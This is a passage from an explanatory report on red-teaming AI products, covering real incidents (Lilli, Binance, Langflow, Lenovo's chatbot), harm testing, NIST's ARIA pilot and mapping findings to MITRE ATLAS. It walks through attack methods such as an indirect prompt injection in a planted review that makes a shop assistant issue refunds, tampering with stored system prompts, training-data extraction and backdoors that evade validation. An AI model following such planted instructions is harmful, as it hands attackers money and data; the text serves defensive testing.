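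The file store the assistant searches needs separate tests. OWASP recommends querying it directly, without the model, using different users' credentials. If one customer's search returns another customer's order, the system has failed even if the model doesn't use the result. Testers with a copy of the store should also try to rebuild the original text from its embeddings, the lists of numbers the search uses to compare passages, because a thief with a stolen backup could try the same.

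The pipeline is the series of steps that turns data and code into a running product. OWASP's supply-chain scenarios include a substituted model and a tampered tool that bypasses the output filter. The shop doesn't train its model, so it has to rely on the provider for much of this work. But it has its own pipeline for the system prompt, the filters and the product files, and it probably builds on free software that strangers maintain.

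Someone may also steal the model. OWASP uses the term model exfiltration for theft of either a model's parameters or its functionality. Copying the parameters usually requires access to the provider's servers. A thief can imitate the functionality by collecting many answers through an ordinary account and training another model on them. A replica lets attackers practise in private before they try the real product.

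### Three kinds of security finding

Some findings are ordinary software flaws that happen to be in an AI product. One was in Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* (2026) warned in August that attackers were using the flaw to run their own code on other people's machines without logging in. It scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and was a code injection, a type of mistake that programmers made long before language models existed. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws under active attack, together with flaws in two conventional products. To fix it, users had to install a newer version. Microsoft's red team found a comparable problem, an outdated component,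 in an AI application that processed video.

Sears Home Services, which repairs appliances, made an even simpler mistake by leaving three databases without passwords. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) describes how the researcher Jeremiah Fowler found them. They held 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings from the company's AI assistants, and some recordings had continued to pick up household noise after the call ended. The flaw was not in the model, but keeping every conversation made the exposure much larger. The kettle shop needs logs to investigate attacks, so its testers should check how long it keeps them and who can read them.

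Other findings are ordinary flaws that the model's presence makes worse. In February 2026 the security startup CodeWall used an AI agent to attack Lilli, the internal assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent gained full read and write access to the main database within two hours. It got in by SQL injection, through one of 22 API addresses that required no login. The developers had used parameterised queries for only part of the input.

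The same database stored Lilli's system prompts, so an attacker could have changed the advice given to tens of thousands of consultants without altering any code. CodeWall adds that such a change would leave no trace in the logs, but the database can record every edit if its owners configure it to.

D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that CodeWall did not publish the exact attack, so outsiders can't confirm every figure. McKinsey told the news site The Stack that its investigation found no evidence that CodeWall or anyone else without authorisation had accessed client data. The two accounts are compatible if the data was exposed but nobody took it.

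Closing the SQL injection would have been only part of the repair. D'Angelo recommends managing prompts and search settings as controlled configuration, so that database access alone is not enough to change them. Wharton suggests asking after any incident whether someone altered the model's behaviour. The kettle shop could check this by rerunning its 200 questions about faulty appliances.

Attacks specific to machine learning exploit how a model learns or what it has learned. In a poisoning attack, someone manipulates the training data, the pipeline or the model to change how the model behaves. Suppose the shop trains its abuse filter on old customer messages, and an attacker adds enough insults labelled as acceptable. The filter will then let similar insults through, even though its code has no bugs.

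OWASP relies on validation to detect poisoning, which means comparing a model's answers with the expected ones on a set of known inputs. Validation works well when poisoning has made the model worse in general. But it can easily miss a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only when a particular trigger appears, because the test set is unlikely to contain the trigger.

Sinha and colleagues describe an attack specific to machine learning, in which researchers extracted OpenAI's training data. The model had memorised some of its training text, and the researchers got it to repeat that text in its answers. They didn't have to break into a server, so better passwords would not have stopped them.

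### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies it.

The intrusion began in June, according to Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026). An engineer on the team responsible for Binance's cryptocurrency wallets downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the team. In September they invited another engineer, who was looking for a job, to interviews at a fake company. The engineer then downloaded a coding test containing malware. The malware reached a work computer,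 where Binance's security software failed to detect it, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026).

On 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of two wallet developers. On one they found a token, a digital pass that let its holder deploy software. Nine days later they ran a malicious script against the service that approves transfers, and emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, reported no sign that anyone had stolen the wallets' secret keys. The attackers seem to have misused a service that already had authority to move the money, much as an attacker who plants a review misuses the shop's refund tool.

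Ori Segal, who runs a company that sells software for spotting suspicious activity in video calls, considers the AI tool the only new element of the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other elements, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and says "none of it required a model".

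It is unclear from public accounts how the AI tool helped the attackers. They may have fooled a model, or they may have used a powerful tool that the hijacked computer could already reach. The first case would call for prompt injection tests, and the second for narrower access rights. Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools. *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that the company has also hired three security firms to review its procedures. Their work may show how the tool was used.

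A red team that examined only the model behind the tool would have missed most of this attack. A more useful exercise would be to give testers an ordinary engineer's laptop and see whether they could reach the wallets, first with the AI tool and then without it. They should also time the response. When an attack succeeds but sets off an alert, OWASP advises testers to consider how much a quick reaction would limit the harm. Binance received an alert about large transfers, but the attackers were still moving money nearly four hours after the first theft, according to *Binance*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. About $2.85 billion was eventually frozen or blocked, less than half of the total.

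### What access the testers need

A clean result means little unless the report also states what access the testers had.

| Access | What testers can examine | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outside user, with or without a customer account | Public APIs, missing login checks, exposed databases, limits on mass querying | Flaws that better testers would find; everything a stolen staff account could reach |
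| Insider, with a staff account or laptop | How far a hijacked employee's access extends; whether searches respect access rights; whether alerts work | Flaws in code that nobody happened to trigger; tampering further up the supply chain |
| Source code, settings and pipeline | How programs build database commands; who can change prompts; where models and data came from | Differences between the reviewed version and the live one; how the model will behave |

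Lilli shows that a clean result from outside testing can be weak evidence of security. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. A widely used free scanner missed it too. CodeWall's agent found it without inside access, using about $20 of AI model computing. Someone reading the source code could have seen the faulty database command without guessing which input would expose it.

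Access to source code has limits too, because the code doesn't show what a model learned in training. The kettle shop can't inspect its provider's training data or search the model's parameters for a backdoor. It can ask the provider for evidence of such tests, and its own report should list the provider's training pipeline as untested.

### How much of this is new?

D'Angelo, a co-founder of the AI testing company Promptfoo, argues that much of what people call AI security is still software security, data security and configuration control. The incidents of 2026 support this view. The attacks on Langflow, Lilli and Binance all began with familiar methods, and the Sears databases were left open. This is what one would expect from Spring and Bawa's argument for using established software testing.

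The opposing case depends on what happens after an attacker gets in and whether anyone can repair the fault. In *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*, Cheah (2026) argues that security teams can give only statistical, and very uncertain, assurances about systems whose answers vary. Like David C, Cheah doubts that prompt injection can be fully fixed. The best evidence for this side comes from experiments, such as one in which CAISI's most effective new attack usually hijacked the agent without needing a conventional software flaw.

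Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, accepts part of each argument. He told The Stack that Lilli's flaws were classic ones, but that the power to rewrite its prompts created a risk for which traditional security frameworks have no category. That slightly overstates the case, since security specialists have long classed unauthorised changes as tampering. Noticing the change is the harder problem, because a tampered prompt may make thousands of answers slightly worse without introducing a wrong number that someone can check, as a tampered price list would.

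The published incidents probably understate attacks specific to machine learning, because a poisoned model could give bad advice for years before anyone suspected an attack, whereas a missing $6.3 billion is hard to overlook. Even so, the kettle shop should begin with login checks, narrow access rights and prompt software updates, because faults in these areas are common and cheap to fix.

### Handing findings to the people who can fix them

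A finding needs an owner who can change the faulty part. At the kettle shop, the payments team would fix a missing limit in the refund tool, and the infrastructure team would fix an open database. One attack may need several owners. For a flaw like Lilli's, one person has to correct the database command, another has to add login checks, and whoever manages the prompts has to move them. Testers should then try the whole attack again, since each team can check only its own repair.

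CodeWall recorded 27 findings and emailed a summary to McKinsey's security team on 1 March. The next day McKinsey's head of security asked for detailed evidence, and the firm closed the API endpoints that required no login. CodeWall checked the fix and published its account on 9 March, after McKinsey's staff had read and amended it. Price regards McKinsey's public disclosure policy as permission to test. Other companies may read their policies more narrowly, so testers would be safer getting explicit consent.

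Employees also have to feel able to report problems. Segal notes that an engineer who ran malware during a job interview can't report it without admitting to job-hunting. Segal has no information that this delayed any reports at Binance, but recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish employees for such reports.

When a supplier's software has a flaw, the supplier normally prepares a fix and then publishes a notice listing the affected versions. Attackers can also learn from the notice where to look. SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* reports that in March they exploited an earlier Langflow flaw within 20 hours, so a customer who installs updates once a month may be far too late.

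A flaw in a supplier's model is harder to handle, because customers usually have no update to install. The provider changes the model or its filters on its own servers, and customers may have to test again to learn whether the change worked. The kettle shop should first try to reproduce the failure without its own system prompt and files, to find out whether the fault lies with the provider or the shop. If the failure persists, the shop should report it to the provider privately, with customers' details removed.

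The shop and the provider then need to agree on when either may publish the finding and who will warn other suppliers. Warning only one supplier may not be enough, as the extraction of OpenAI's training data showed. Until the provider fixes the problem, the shop can lower the refund limit or switch the tool off. If the provider replies that the behaviour is a known limitation it doesn't plan to fix, the shop has to keep its own safeguard or rent a different model.

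## What does the responsible-AI layer test?

Testers at the responsible-AI layer look for harm to people, whatever caused it. For example, the kettle shop's assistant might tell a customer to dry a wet kettle in the oven, and secure servers and a strict refund limit would not prevent that.

| Harm | How it could reach an honest customer | Who could judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair treatment | The assistant refuses more refunds to people who write in a regional dialect | Speakers of the dialect, with someone who can compare refusal rates |
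| Unsafe advice | It explains how to open an appliance that is still plugged in | An electrician |
| False information | It invents a two-year warranty | Staff who know the real terms |
| Privacy loss | It mentions one family member's order to another who shares the account | A privacy specialist |
| Poor response to distress | A customer mentions wanting to die, and it replies with the returns policy | A mental health professional |

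All of these failures can happen without an attacker. The text a model predicts can be false or suit some customers better than others. Customers may also leave out the detail that makes an answer dangerous, because they don't know it matters. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, gives the example of Google's AI search summaries, which told people that eating rocks could be healthy.

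### From a policy to a repeatable test

The shop first needs a written policy on what counts as harm. Ofcom recommends a clear definition for each harm, with examples of content that meets it. For electrical advice, the policy might let the assistant tell customers to unplug an appliance and call a repairer, but not explain how to open the casing. It should also list what the assistant must not withhold, such as how to descale a kettle. Ofcom wants companies to be ready to cancel a launch if no safeguard would protect users well enough.

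The team then chooses scenarios and testers. Ofcom gives a fictional example of a social media service checking whether a new chatbot would show children content that promotes eating disorders. One persona is a child who comes across such content while asking about food and exercise, and another is a child with an eating disorder who searches for such content. The shop's personas might include a tenant with a sparking socket, or an elderly customer who chats about kettles because they have nobody else to talk to. Someone who works with lonely or distressed people should help write the elderly customer's case, because programmers may not know what such a person would say.

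Testers can usually find unsafe advice by reading one conversation at a time, but a single refused refund is poor evidence of unfair treatment. To test for unfair treatment, they send the same request many times, changing only the customer's name or dialect, and compare the results. An individual tester wouldn't notice if the assistant granted 90% of one group's requests and 85% of the other's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the team needs about 680 conversations per group.

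The people who then judge the conversations get tired. One person Ofcom interviewed said that reviewers often reach saturation after 20 hours. Automatic classifiers avoid this problem but make errors. One developer's classifier mistook belly buttons for sexual content, and Ofcom found that a popular tool misjudged 87% of the real hate speech in a test set. Language models used as judges also make errors, at rates that unit testers have to measure. The grading scale also matters. The safety company ActiveFence distinguishes a proper refusal from a reply that is harmless only because the model didn't understand the request, since a more capable model might understand and comply.

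At least two people should grade some of the same answers, so that the team can measure disagreement. Suppose two graders read 100 answers and each flags ten, but only five of those are the same. They gave matching verdicts on 90 answers, which sounds good until we notice that two people flagging ten answers each at random would match on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

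Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of matching verdicts and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. The two graders score (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Someone should then read the disputed answers. A clearer policy will settle some disputes, but others reflect real differences of opinion. If a joke is about one community and only graders from that community find it insulting, a majority vote could discard their judgement. The shop should keep each grader's verdict and decide openly whose view the policy will follow.

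Finally, the team turns its findings into a repeatable test by saving the scenarios, the wording, the policy and the graders' instructions. Repeating a test can show that changes to safeguards have not helped. Ofcom cites 2023 research by NewsGuard, an organisation that tracks misinformation, on chatbots from OpenAI and Google. Both companies had reportedly strengthened their safeguards, but five months later the chatbots repeated false stories as readily as before.

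### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST tried several of these methods together in a pilot of its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) describe in a paper of the same name.

NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) divides the pilot into three levels. Model testing uses fixed prompts to confirm that an application can do what its maker claims. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary purpose, and researchers study what happens.

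NIST used harmless scenarios as stand-ins for more serious risks:

- **TV Spoilers.** The application discusses a series without giving away the plot. This stands in for protecting private, proprietary or dangerous information.
- **Meal Planner.** It suggests food that fits the user's diet. This stands in for risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias.
- **Pathfinder.** It helps plan a trip. This stands in for the risk that a model will state falsehoods confidently, such as directions for driving from San Diego to Honolulu.

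Harmless scenarios let the public take part without exposing anyone to disturbing material, but a good result on one may reveal little about the real risk it stands in for. The meal planner fails when it ignores a need the user has stated, such as a nut allergy, whereas biased systems often treat people worse because of something they never mentioned. The pilot's scores measured only validity and reliability, which is roughly whether the applications did their job and did it consistently.

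The red-teaming level was open to any adult living in the United States. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public AI evaluations, ran it with NIST in September and October 2024, and 457 people enrolled (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*). Field testers instead planned a meal or trip of their own, rated the application's accuracy and helpfulness, and estimated how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, as the test materials in NIST (2025) show. That estimate is useful because bad advice does most of its damage when people follow it.

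Seven annotators judged 508 conversations from the pilot. An application could violate its rules by releasing forbidden content or by withholding permitted content. In 741 judgements on whether a violation had occurred, annotators answered yes 185 times and no 445 times. They couldn't tell in the other 111 (15%), even about spoilers and recipes. NIST also gives a smaller set of calibrated judgements, with 49 violations and 218 passes. The violation rate was 18% in that set and 29% among the definite answers in the first. The two sets differ in size, so calibration may not explain the whole gap, but a reader who saw only one rate would be overconfident.

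In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) give detailed results for three of the applications. They used annotations of 196 conversations and questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. They converted every answer to a 0-to-10 scale, with higher numbers for greater risk, and combined the answers within each level. The overall score is the highest of the three level scores.

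| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B: TV without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C: meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Each of the three applications scored worst at a different level, so a team that ran only one kind of test could have missed the worst score for two of them. Readers can't use the rows to rank the applications, because each had a different task and the scores have no margins of error.

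Application B shows that asking users can give a different result from reading their conversations. Its field testers reported no spoilers, giving a risk score of 0, but annotators who read the field-test conversations scored rule violations at 3.26. Both could be right, because the application may have withheld harmless information, or the users may not have recognised a spoiler for a show they hadn't seen. The users were still fairly dissatisfied, scoring it 5 out of 10 for both unhelpfulness and incompleteness.

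Application C has the opposite pattern, with the worst score on scripted prompts and the best in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems the annotators caught, the model may handle scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real use. The meal scenario had only eight scripted prompts. Because the overall score takes the worst level, those eight prompts alone made C look like a moderate risk. This scoring method is cautious, but it means the overall score can depend entirely on the least reliable measurement.

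NIST has since published instructions for others to follow this approach, the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the parts of such an evaluation. The manual came out on 18 September 2026, according to NIST's list of publications.

### How common is a harm?

Microsoft warns against treating striking examples as a measure of how common a harm is. Testers choose conversations likely to produce the harm, so their failure rate doesn't show how often customers would meet it. Suppose the kettle shop's testers hold 1,000 conversations about faulty appliances, pressing hard for dangerous advice, and get it in 100. The 10% failure rate applies only to those testers and conversations. If only one customer conversation in 500 is about a faulty appliance, and an ordinary question about one draws dangerous advice 1% of the time, the rate across all customer conversations is 1/500 × 1/100,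 or one in 50,000. With 10,000 conversations a month, the shop would expect one case every five months.

The opposite error is also possible. If the assistant gives everyone an out-of-date returns deadline, testers looking for electrocution risks and abuse may never ask about returns, and so miss the shop's most common failure.

To estimate how common a harm is, the shop needs conversations that represent its customers. Reviewers could check a random sample of real conversations, with suitable privacy protection, or the shop could survey customers about their experiences. Ofcom lists both methods as alternatives to red teaming, though it considers random spot checks among the least rigorous. Spot checks work poorly for rare harms, since a sample of 1,000 conversations would probably contain no case of a one-in-50,000 failure. For rare harms, the shop can estimate the two parts of the calculation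 separately, using its logs to find how often customers ask about faulty appliances and a test with realistic questions to find how often the answers are dangerous.

Field testing is meant to fill this gap. NIST expects large numbers of ordinary interactions to show how often an application helps or harms people, and which people. The pilot's results cover 19 field testers, too few to show this. A problem that affects one user in 20 would affect nobody in a random group of 19 about 38% of the time, and a problem confined to one minority could be missed more often.

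### What an exercise costs

Ofcom divides a red-teaming exercise into four steps: planning, attacking the model, analysing the results and acting on them. It estimated the work for the fictional chatbot, assuming the service had never run such an exercise.

| Step | Work in the example | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Assemble the team, define eating disorder content, write personas | 43 |
| Attack | Write prompts by hand, use a language model to expand them to 10,000, run them | 55 |
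| Analyse | Work out which content and which kinds of attack succeeded most often | 30 |
| Act | Write the report; add filters before launch | 15 for the report |

The total is 143 person-days for a team of 12: an AI specialist, a specialist in the harm and ten technologists. Running the attacks takes less than 40% of that time, so a company that budgets only for people to attack the chatbot would badly underestimate the work. The estimate excludes computing costs, which Ofcom expects to be low for most services, and repair costs, which depend on what the testers find. Experts told Ofcom that companies find safeguards hard to implement and may skip that step in their hurry to launch.

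The example is fictional, so its figures indicate little more than scale. Companies publish only fragments of their real costs. For GPT-4, OpenAI reportedly paid 50 experts about $100 an hour for 10 to 40 hours each, or $50,000 to $200,000 before staff time. Anthropic took eight months to collect nearly 40,000 prompts from 324 online workers at $15 to $20 an hour. Both exercises date from the early years of chatbots. Automated tools have since made prompts much cheaper to produce, but they do less to reduce the cost of deciding what counts as harm.

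The kettle shop can't spare 12 people, but Ofcom thinks even one person looking at a few harms can do useful work. The shop might hire an electrician for several days and rely on the AI company's own tests for hate speech. Whatever the budget, testers in the UK can't try to generate child sexual abuse material to see whether a model will produce it, because making or possessing it is a crime.

### Public and regional exercises

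The 2023 exercise at DEF CON showed that organisers could get a large crowd to test chatbots. Later exercises have been more selective about who takes part and what they look for. Kennedy and colleagues argue that a developer's own team is likely to be too uniform and to look for harms the developer has already named, while members of the public know what counts as harmful where they live.

The best performers in ARIA's online red teaming went on to an in-person event at a security conference in Virginia in October 2024. Four organisations submitted products, including a video generator and a tool that answers questions about documents. The testers also assessed how well NIST's Generative AI Profile worked as a guide to the risks. About 40 researchers took part and found 139 new ways to make the systems fail, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability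 study under wraps*. The government reportedly held back the results for political reasons, and a public exercise is much less useful if the public can't read its findings.

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran an exercise with Humane Intelligence to test models for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries and languages in the Asia-Pacific region. Participants took part in person and online. Kennedy and colleagues report that the results helped the organisers build new benchmarks, so one round of human judgement could inform many later automatic tests.

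In an exercise that Ofcom describes, ActiveFence had specialists write more than 20,000 prompts in seven languages. The Bengali prompts on hate speech used the phrases of a particular nationalist movement in Bangladesh, which a translator working from an English list of slurs would have had no reason to include.

The case for public testers is plausible but not yet well tested. Several of the people who wrote Kennedy's paper worked for the organisations that ran these events. The paper also doesn't compare a public team with an in-house one on the same product, which would show whether the public finds different harms or mostly the same ones at greater expense.

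Microsoft took another route to outside expertise on 27 July 2026, when it announced its External Red Team Alliance in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026). Microsoft's reasoning, which resembles Kennedy's, is that some of the most serious failures depend on specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge that no single company team can have. Its red team is funding 18 university labs on six continents, with no conditions on what they study, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats*.

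The Sociotechnical Safety Lab at the University of Washington, one of the recipients, received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*). A group at New York University received the same amount to research the longer-term effects of highly capable AI (NYU, 2026). If every lab received $25,000, the total would be $450,000.

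Gifts without conditions protect the labs' independence better than a contract to test a named product would. But they don't require any lab to test anything Microsoft makes, so the alliance is closer to research funding than to a testing programme. Its value for product safety will depend on whether the labs get useful access to models and whether Microsoft acts on results it did not commission.

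### Does this work belong in red teaming?

If a supplier tells the kettle shop that its model has "passed red teaming", the shop can't tell whether anyone tested for data theft, biased answers or both, because people define the term differently. Some security specialists prefer to keep the term for exercises that imitate an attacker, which would make the supplier's statement clearer.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) supports part of this complaint. It found no agreement on the scope or structure of AI red teaming, or on how to judge the results. Exercises differed in the attacker they assumed, what they tested and the follow-up. The paper accepts red teaming as a broad term for many kinds of evaluation. However, it argues that using red teaming as an answer to every regulatory concern about safety verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting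 them.

Those who favour a broad meaning reply that a customer who gets an electric shock doesn't care whether an attacker was involved. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to ask what the makers did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in real conditions. The broad meaning is also practical, because the same weakness can lead to both attacks and accidents. If a tester finds that a long, rambling message makes the assistant stop following its safety rules, an attacker could exploit that weakness and an ordinary customer could trigger it by accident.

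Official bodies do not agree on what counts as red teaming. Ofcom includes harmless questions from ordinary users as a red-teaming scenario. In ARIA, NIST reserves the term for adversarial testing and calls testing under ordinary use "field testing", but applies both to the same product. *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, by Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, also treats the two as separate activities within one evaluation.

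NIST's usage seems better for reporting results, because readers can see which tests a product went through and which it didn't. The danger is that a company adopts the narrow term and then funds only the tests it covers. If the kettle shop's red team covers only attackers, the shop also has to give someone the time and money to test with the tenant, the lonely customer and the person writing in dialect.

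## How do findings map onto MITRE ATLAS?

Labelling a finding with an ATLAS entry gives it a name that people outside the company can look up. If the kettle shop tells its model provider only that "the assistant paid a stranger", the provider may not know what kind of failure to look for. Adding the ATLAS number for indirect prompt injection lets the provider read the definition, compare similar attacks on other products and see which defences MITRE suggests.

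According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, the catalogue began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and others and relaunched as ATLAS in 2021. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of what attackers do to ordinary computer systems. In a fact sheet, MITRE (2023) calls the two complementary and lists internal red teaming among the uses of ATLAS.

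### Tactics, techniques and identifiers

ATLAS groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's aim, such as getting into the system (Initial Access) or stealing data (Exfiltration). Some techniques have narrower sub-techniques, and every entry has an ID. Prompt injection is AML.T0051, or T0051 for short. Its sub-techniques are T0051.000 for direct injection, T0051.001 for indirect injection and T0051.002 for triggered injection, in which a later event activates planted instructions.

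The July 2026 edition of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, from Reconnaissance to Impact. Fourteen of them have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which means getting a way to use the model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as poisoning the model or training a copy to practise on. Attacks can skip tactics or use them in a different order.

One technique can serve several tactics. AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0053), in which an attacker gets an agent to use one of its tools, appears under Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement. The attacker may want to run a program, gain permissions or reach another system, so testers should record the tactic as well as the technique.

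ATLAS also has mitigations, whose IDs start with M, and case studies, whose IDs start with CS. Each mitigation links to the techniques it is meant to counter. Each case study breaks an attack into steps and gives a tactic, a technique and a short explanation for each step.

MITRE classifies a case study as an "incident" if the attack was real and as an "exercise" if researchers were demonstrating it. Of the 21 cases numbered CS0047 to CS0067, only four are incidents and the other 17 are exercises, so ATLAS is better evidence of what attackers could do than of what they usually do. In one of the incidents, someone published a working email tool for AI agents, waited until it had more than 1,000 downloads a week, and then released a version that secretly copied users' emails to an outside address.

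### Growth and monthly releases

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (2.0.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | None listed | 13 |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| July 2026 (2026.07) | 16 | 101 | 77 | 37 | 68 |

The 2021 figures come from a release note by MITRE (2021), and the September 2025 figures from MITRE's *Updates* (2025). Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* quotes the November figures from the official change log. The July 2026 figures are counts of the entries in MITRE's data file, except those for mitigations and case studies, which are the highest number assigned.

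Other published counts can mislead. EC-Council, a training company, gives 170 techniques, apparently by adding sub-techniques to techniques. LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS* lists the November 2025 figures under a February 2026 release. These differences matter when a supplier advertises how much of ATLAS it tests. One that has tried 80 techniques could claim 95% of the November 2025 list or 79% of the July 2026 list. With sub-techniques included in the total, the same 80 would be only 45% of the July list.

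*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, May 2026) announced that MITRE had moved to monthly releases. It also described a project with 16 companies, including banks, security firms and Microsoft, that had helped to develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Much of the new material concerns agents. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, contributed to several entries, including one for web pages designed to lure an agent into clicking something harmful. Such contributions add recent attacks to the catalogue quickly, but they may also make it grow fastest where security companies have products to sell.

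Frequent ATLAS releases can make old labels hard to interpret. T0053 was called "LLM Plugin Compromise" until September 2025, so two reports may use different names for the same technique. The July 2026 numbering also skips T0019 and T0104, which suggests that MITRE has withdrawn or merged some entries. A finding should therefore give the release along with the number.

### What the maturity label means

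In September 2025 MITRE added a label for the strength of the evidence that a technique works:

- **Feasible:** it has worked in research or an academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realised:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

A technique and its sub-techniques can have different labels. For example, acquiring public AI material, such as models and data, is labelled "realised", but the sub-technique for acquiring datasets is labelled only "demonstrated". Testers should map each finding to the narrowest entry that fits, or they may overstate the evidence.

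Users can now filter the catalogue by maturity, and MITRE has treated the label as a rough guide to how likely an attack is. It is very rough, because one known incident is enough to label a technique "realised", however rarely attackers use it. An attack that victims seldom notice, such as poisoning, may stay at a lower level even if it is common.

The label also doesn't show how well a technique works against a particular product. If a technique labelled feasible succeeds in 30 of 100 tries against the shop's assistant and one labelled realised fails every time, the shop should address the feasible one first.

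### Mapping a finding

For the planted kettle review, the testers first split the attack into stages: the scammer posts the review, the model follows the instructions in it, the refund tool issues a refund, and the shop loses money.

For each stage, they ask what the attacker was trying to achieve and then how. Posting the review fits T0093, under Initial Access, which MITRE's case studies use when someone plants text in a system by a public route. The model following that text is indirect prompt injection (T0051.001), under Execution. The refund is T0053, and it fits best under Privilege Escalation because the scammer has no authority to issue refunds. The loss fits T0048.000 (financial harm), under Impact.

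Some of these choices are debatable, including MITRE's own. Two of its case studies describe assistants that read a planted email when the user makes an ordinary request. MITRE labels that step "triggered" injection for Microsoft 365 Copilot (CS0059) and "indirect" injection for ChatGPT (CS0066). Either label is defensible, but a company that counted its findings by sub-technique would get different totals depending on who labelled them. Testers should write a sentence explaining each choice, as MITRE does, so that others can check it.

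Next, the testers record the release and attach a mitigation to the stage it would interrupt. MITRE recommends restricting an agent's tools once untrusted text has reached the model (M0030). The shop could require confirmation of any refund the assistant proposes after reading a review. MITRE also recommends human approval (M0029), but warns that it takes staff time and suggests matching oversight to the consequences, as the shop does by sending only large refunds to a clerk. A mitigation linked to a technique in ATLAS may not work on this product, so the testers still have to repeat the attack after the repair.

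Finally, the testers record what has no match in ATLAS. The refund tool never checked whether the money was going back to the original card. ATLAS techniques describe what attackers do, so the shop needs its own field for this weakness in its code, as well as fields for failure rate and severity. If no technique fits one of the attacker's actions, the testers should leave the label blank and describe the action. Using the nearest technique instead could hide a new kind of attack that the shop could submit to MITRE.

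ATLAS can also help before testing. In July 2026 MITRE added AI red teaming to the catalogue as a mitigation, M0035. In that entry, MITRE advises teams to use ATLAS to choose relevant attacks, rank them by likelihood and severity, and document unsuccessful attempts as well as successful ones. From those records, the shop would know which techniques its assistant had resisted and which nobody had tried.

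### A worked example from Lenovo

In August 2025, Cybernews researchers found a stored cross-site scripting flaw in Lena, Lenovo's support chatbot. They got Lena to produce web code, which the site saved in the conversation. When a support worker opened the conversation, the code ran in their browser. MITRE's case study, CS0060, divides the attack into 11 steps.

| Step | What happened | Tactic | Technique |
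|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The researchers set up a server | Resource Development | T0008 |
| 2 | They wrote a prompt | Resource Development | T0065 |
| 3 | They opened the public chat | AI Model Access | T0047 |
| 4 | They got harmful content into the support system | Initial Access | T0093 |
| 5 | Lena followed their instructions | Execution | T0051.000 |
| 6 | A support worker opened the conversation | Execution | T0011 |
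| 7 | The code ran in the worker's browser | Execution | T0050 |
| 8 | The code read the cookie that kept the worker logged in | Credential Access | T0113 |
| 9 | The browser sent the cookie to the server | Exfiltration | T0077 |
| 10 | An attacker could have used the worker's account | Lateral Movement | T0091.001 |
| 11 | Workers and customers could have suffered harm | Impact | T0048 |

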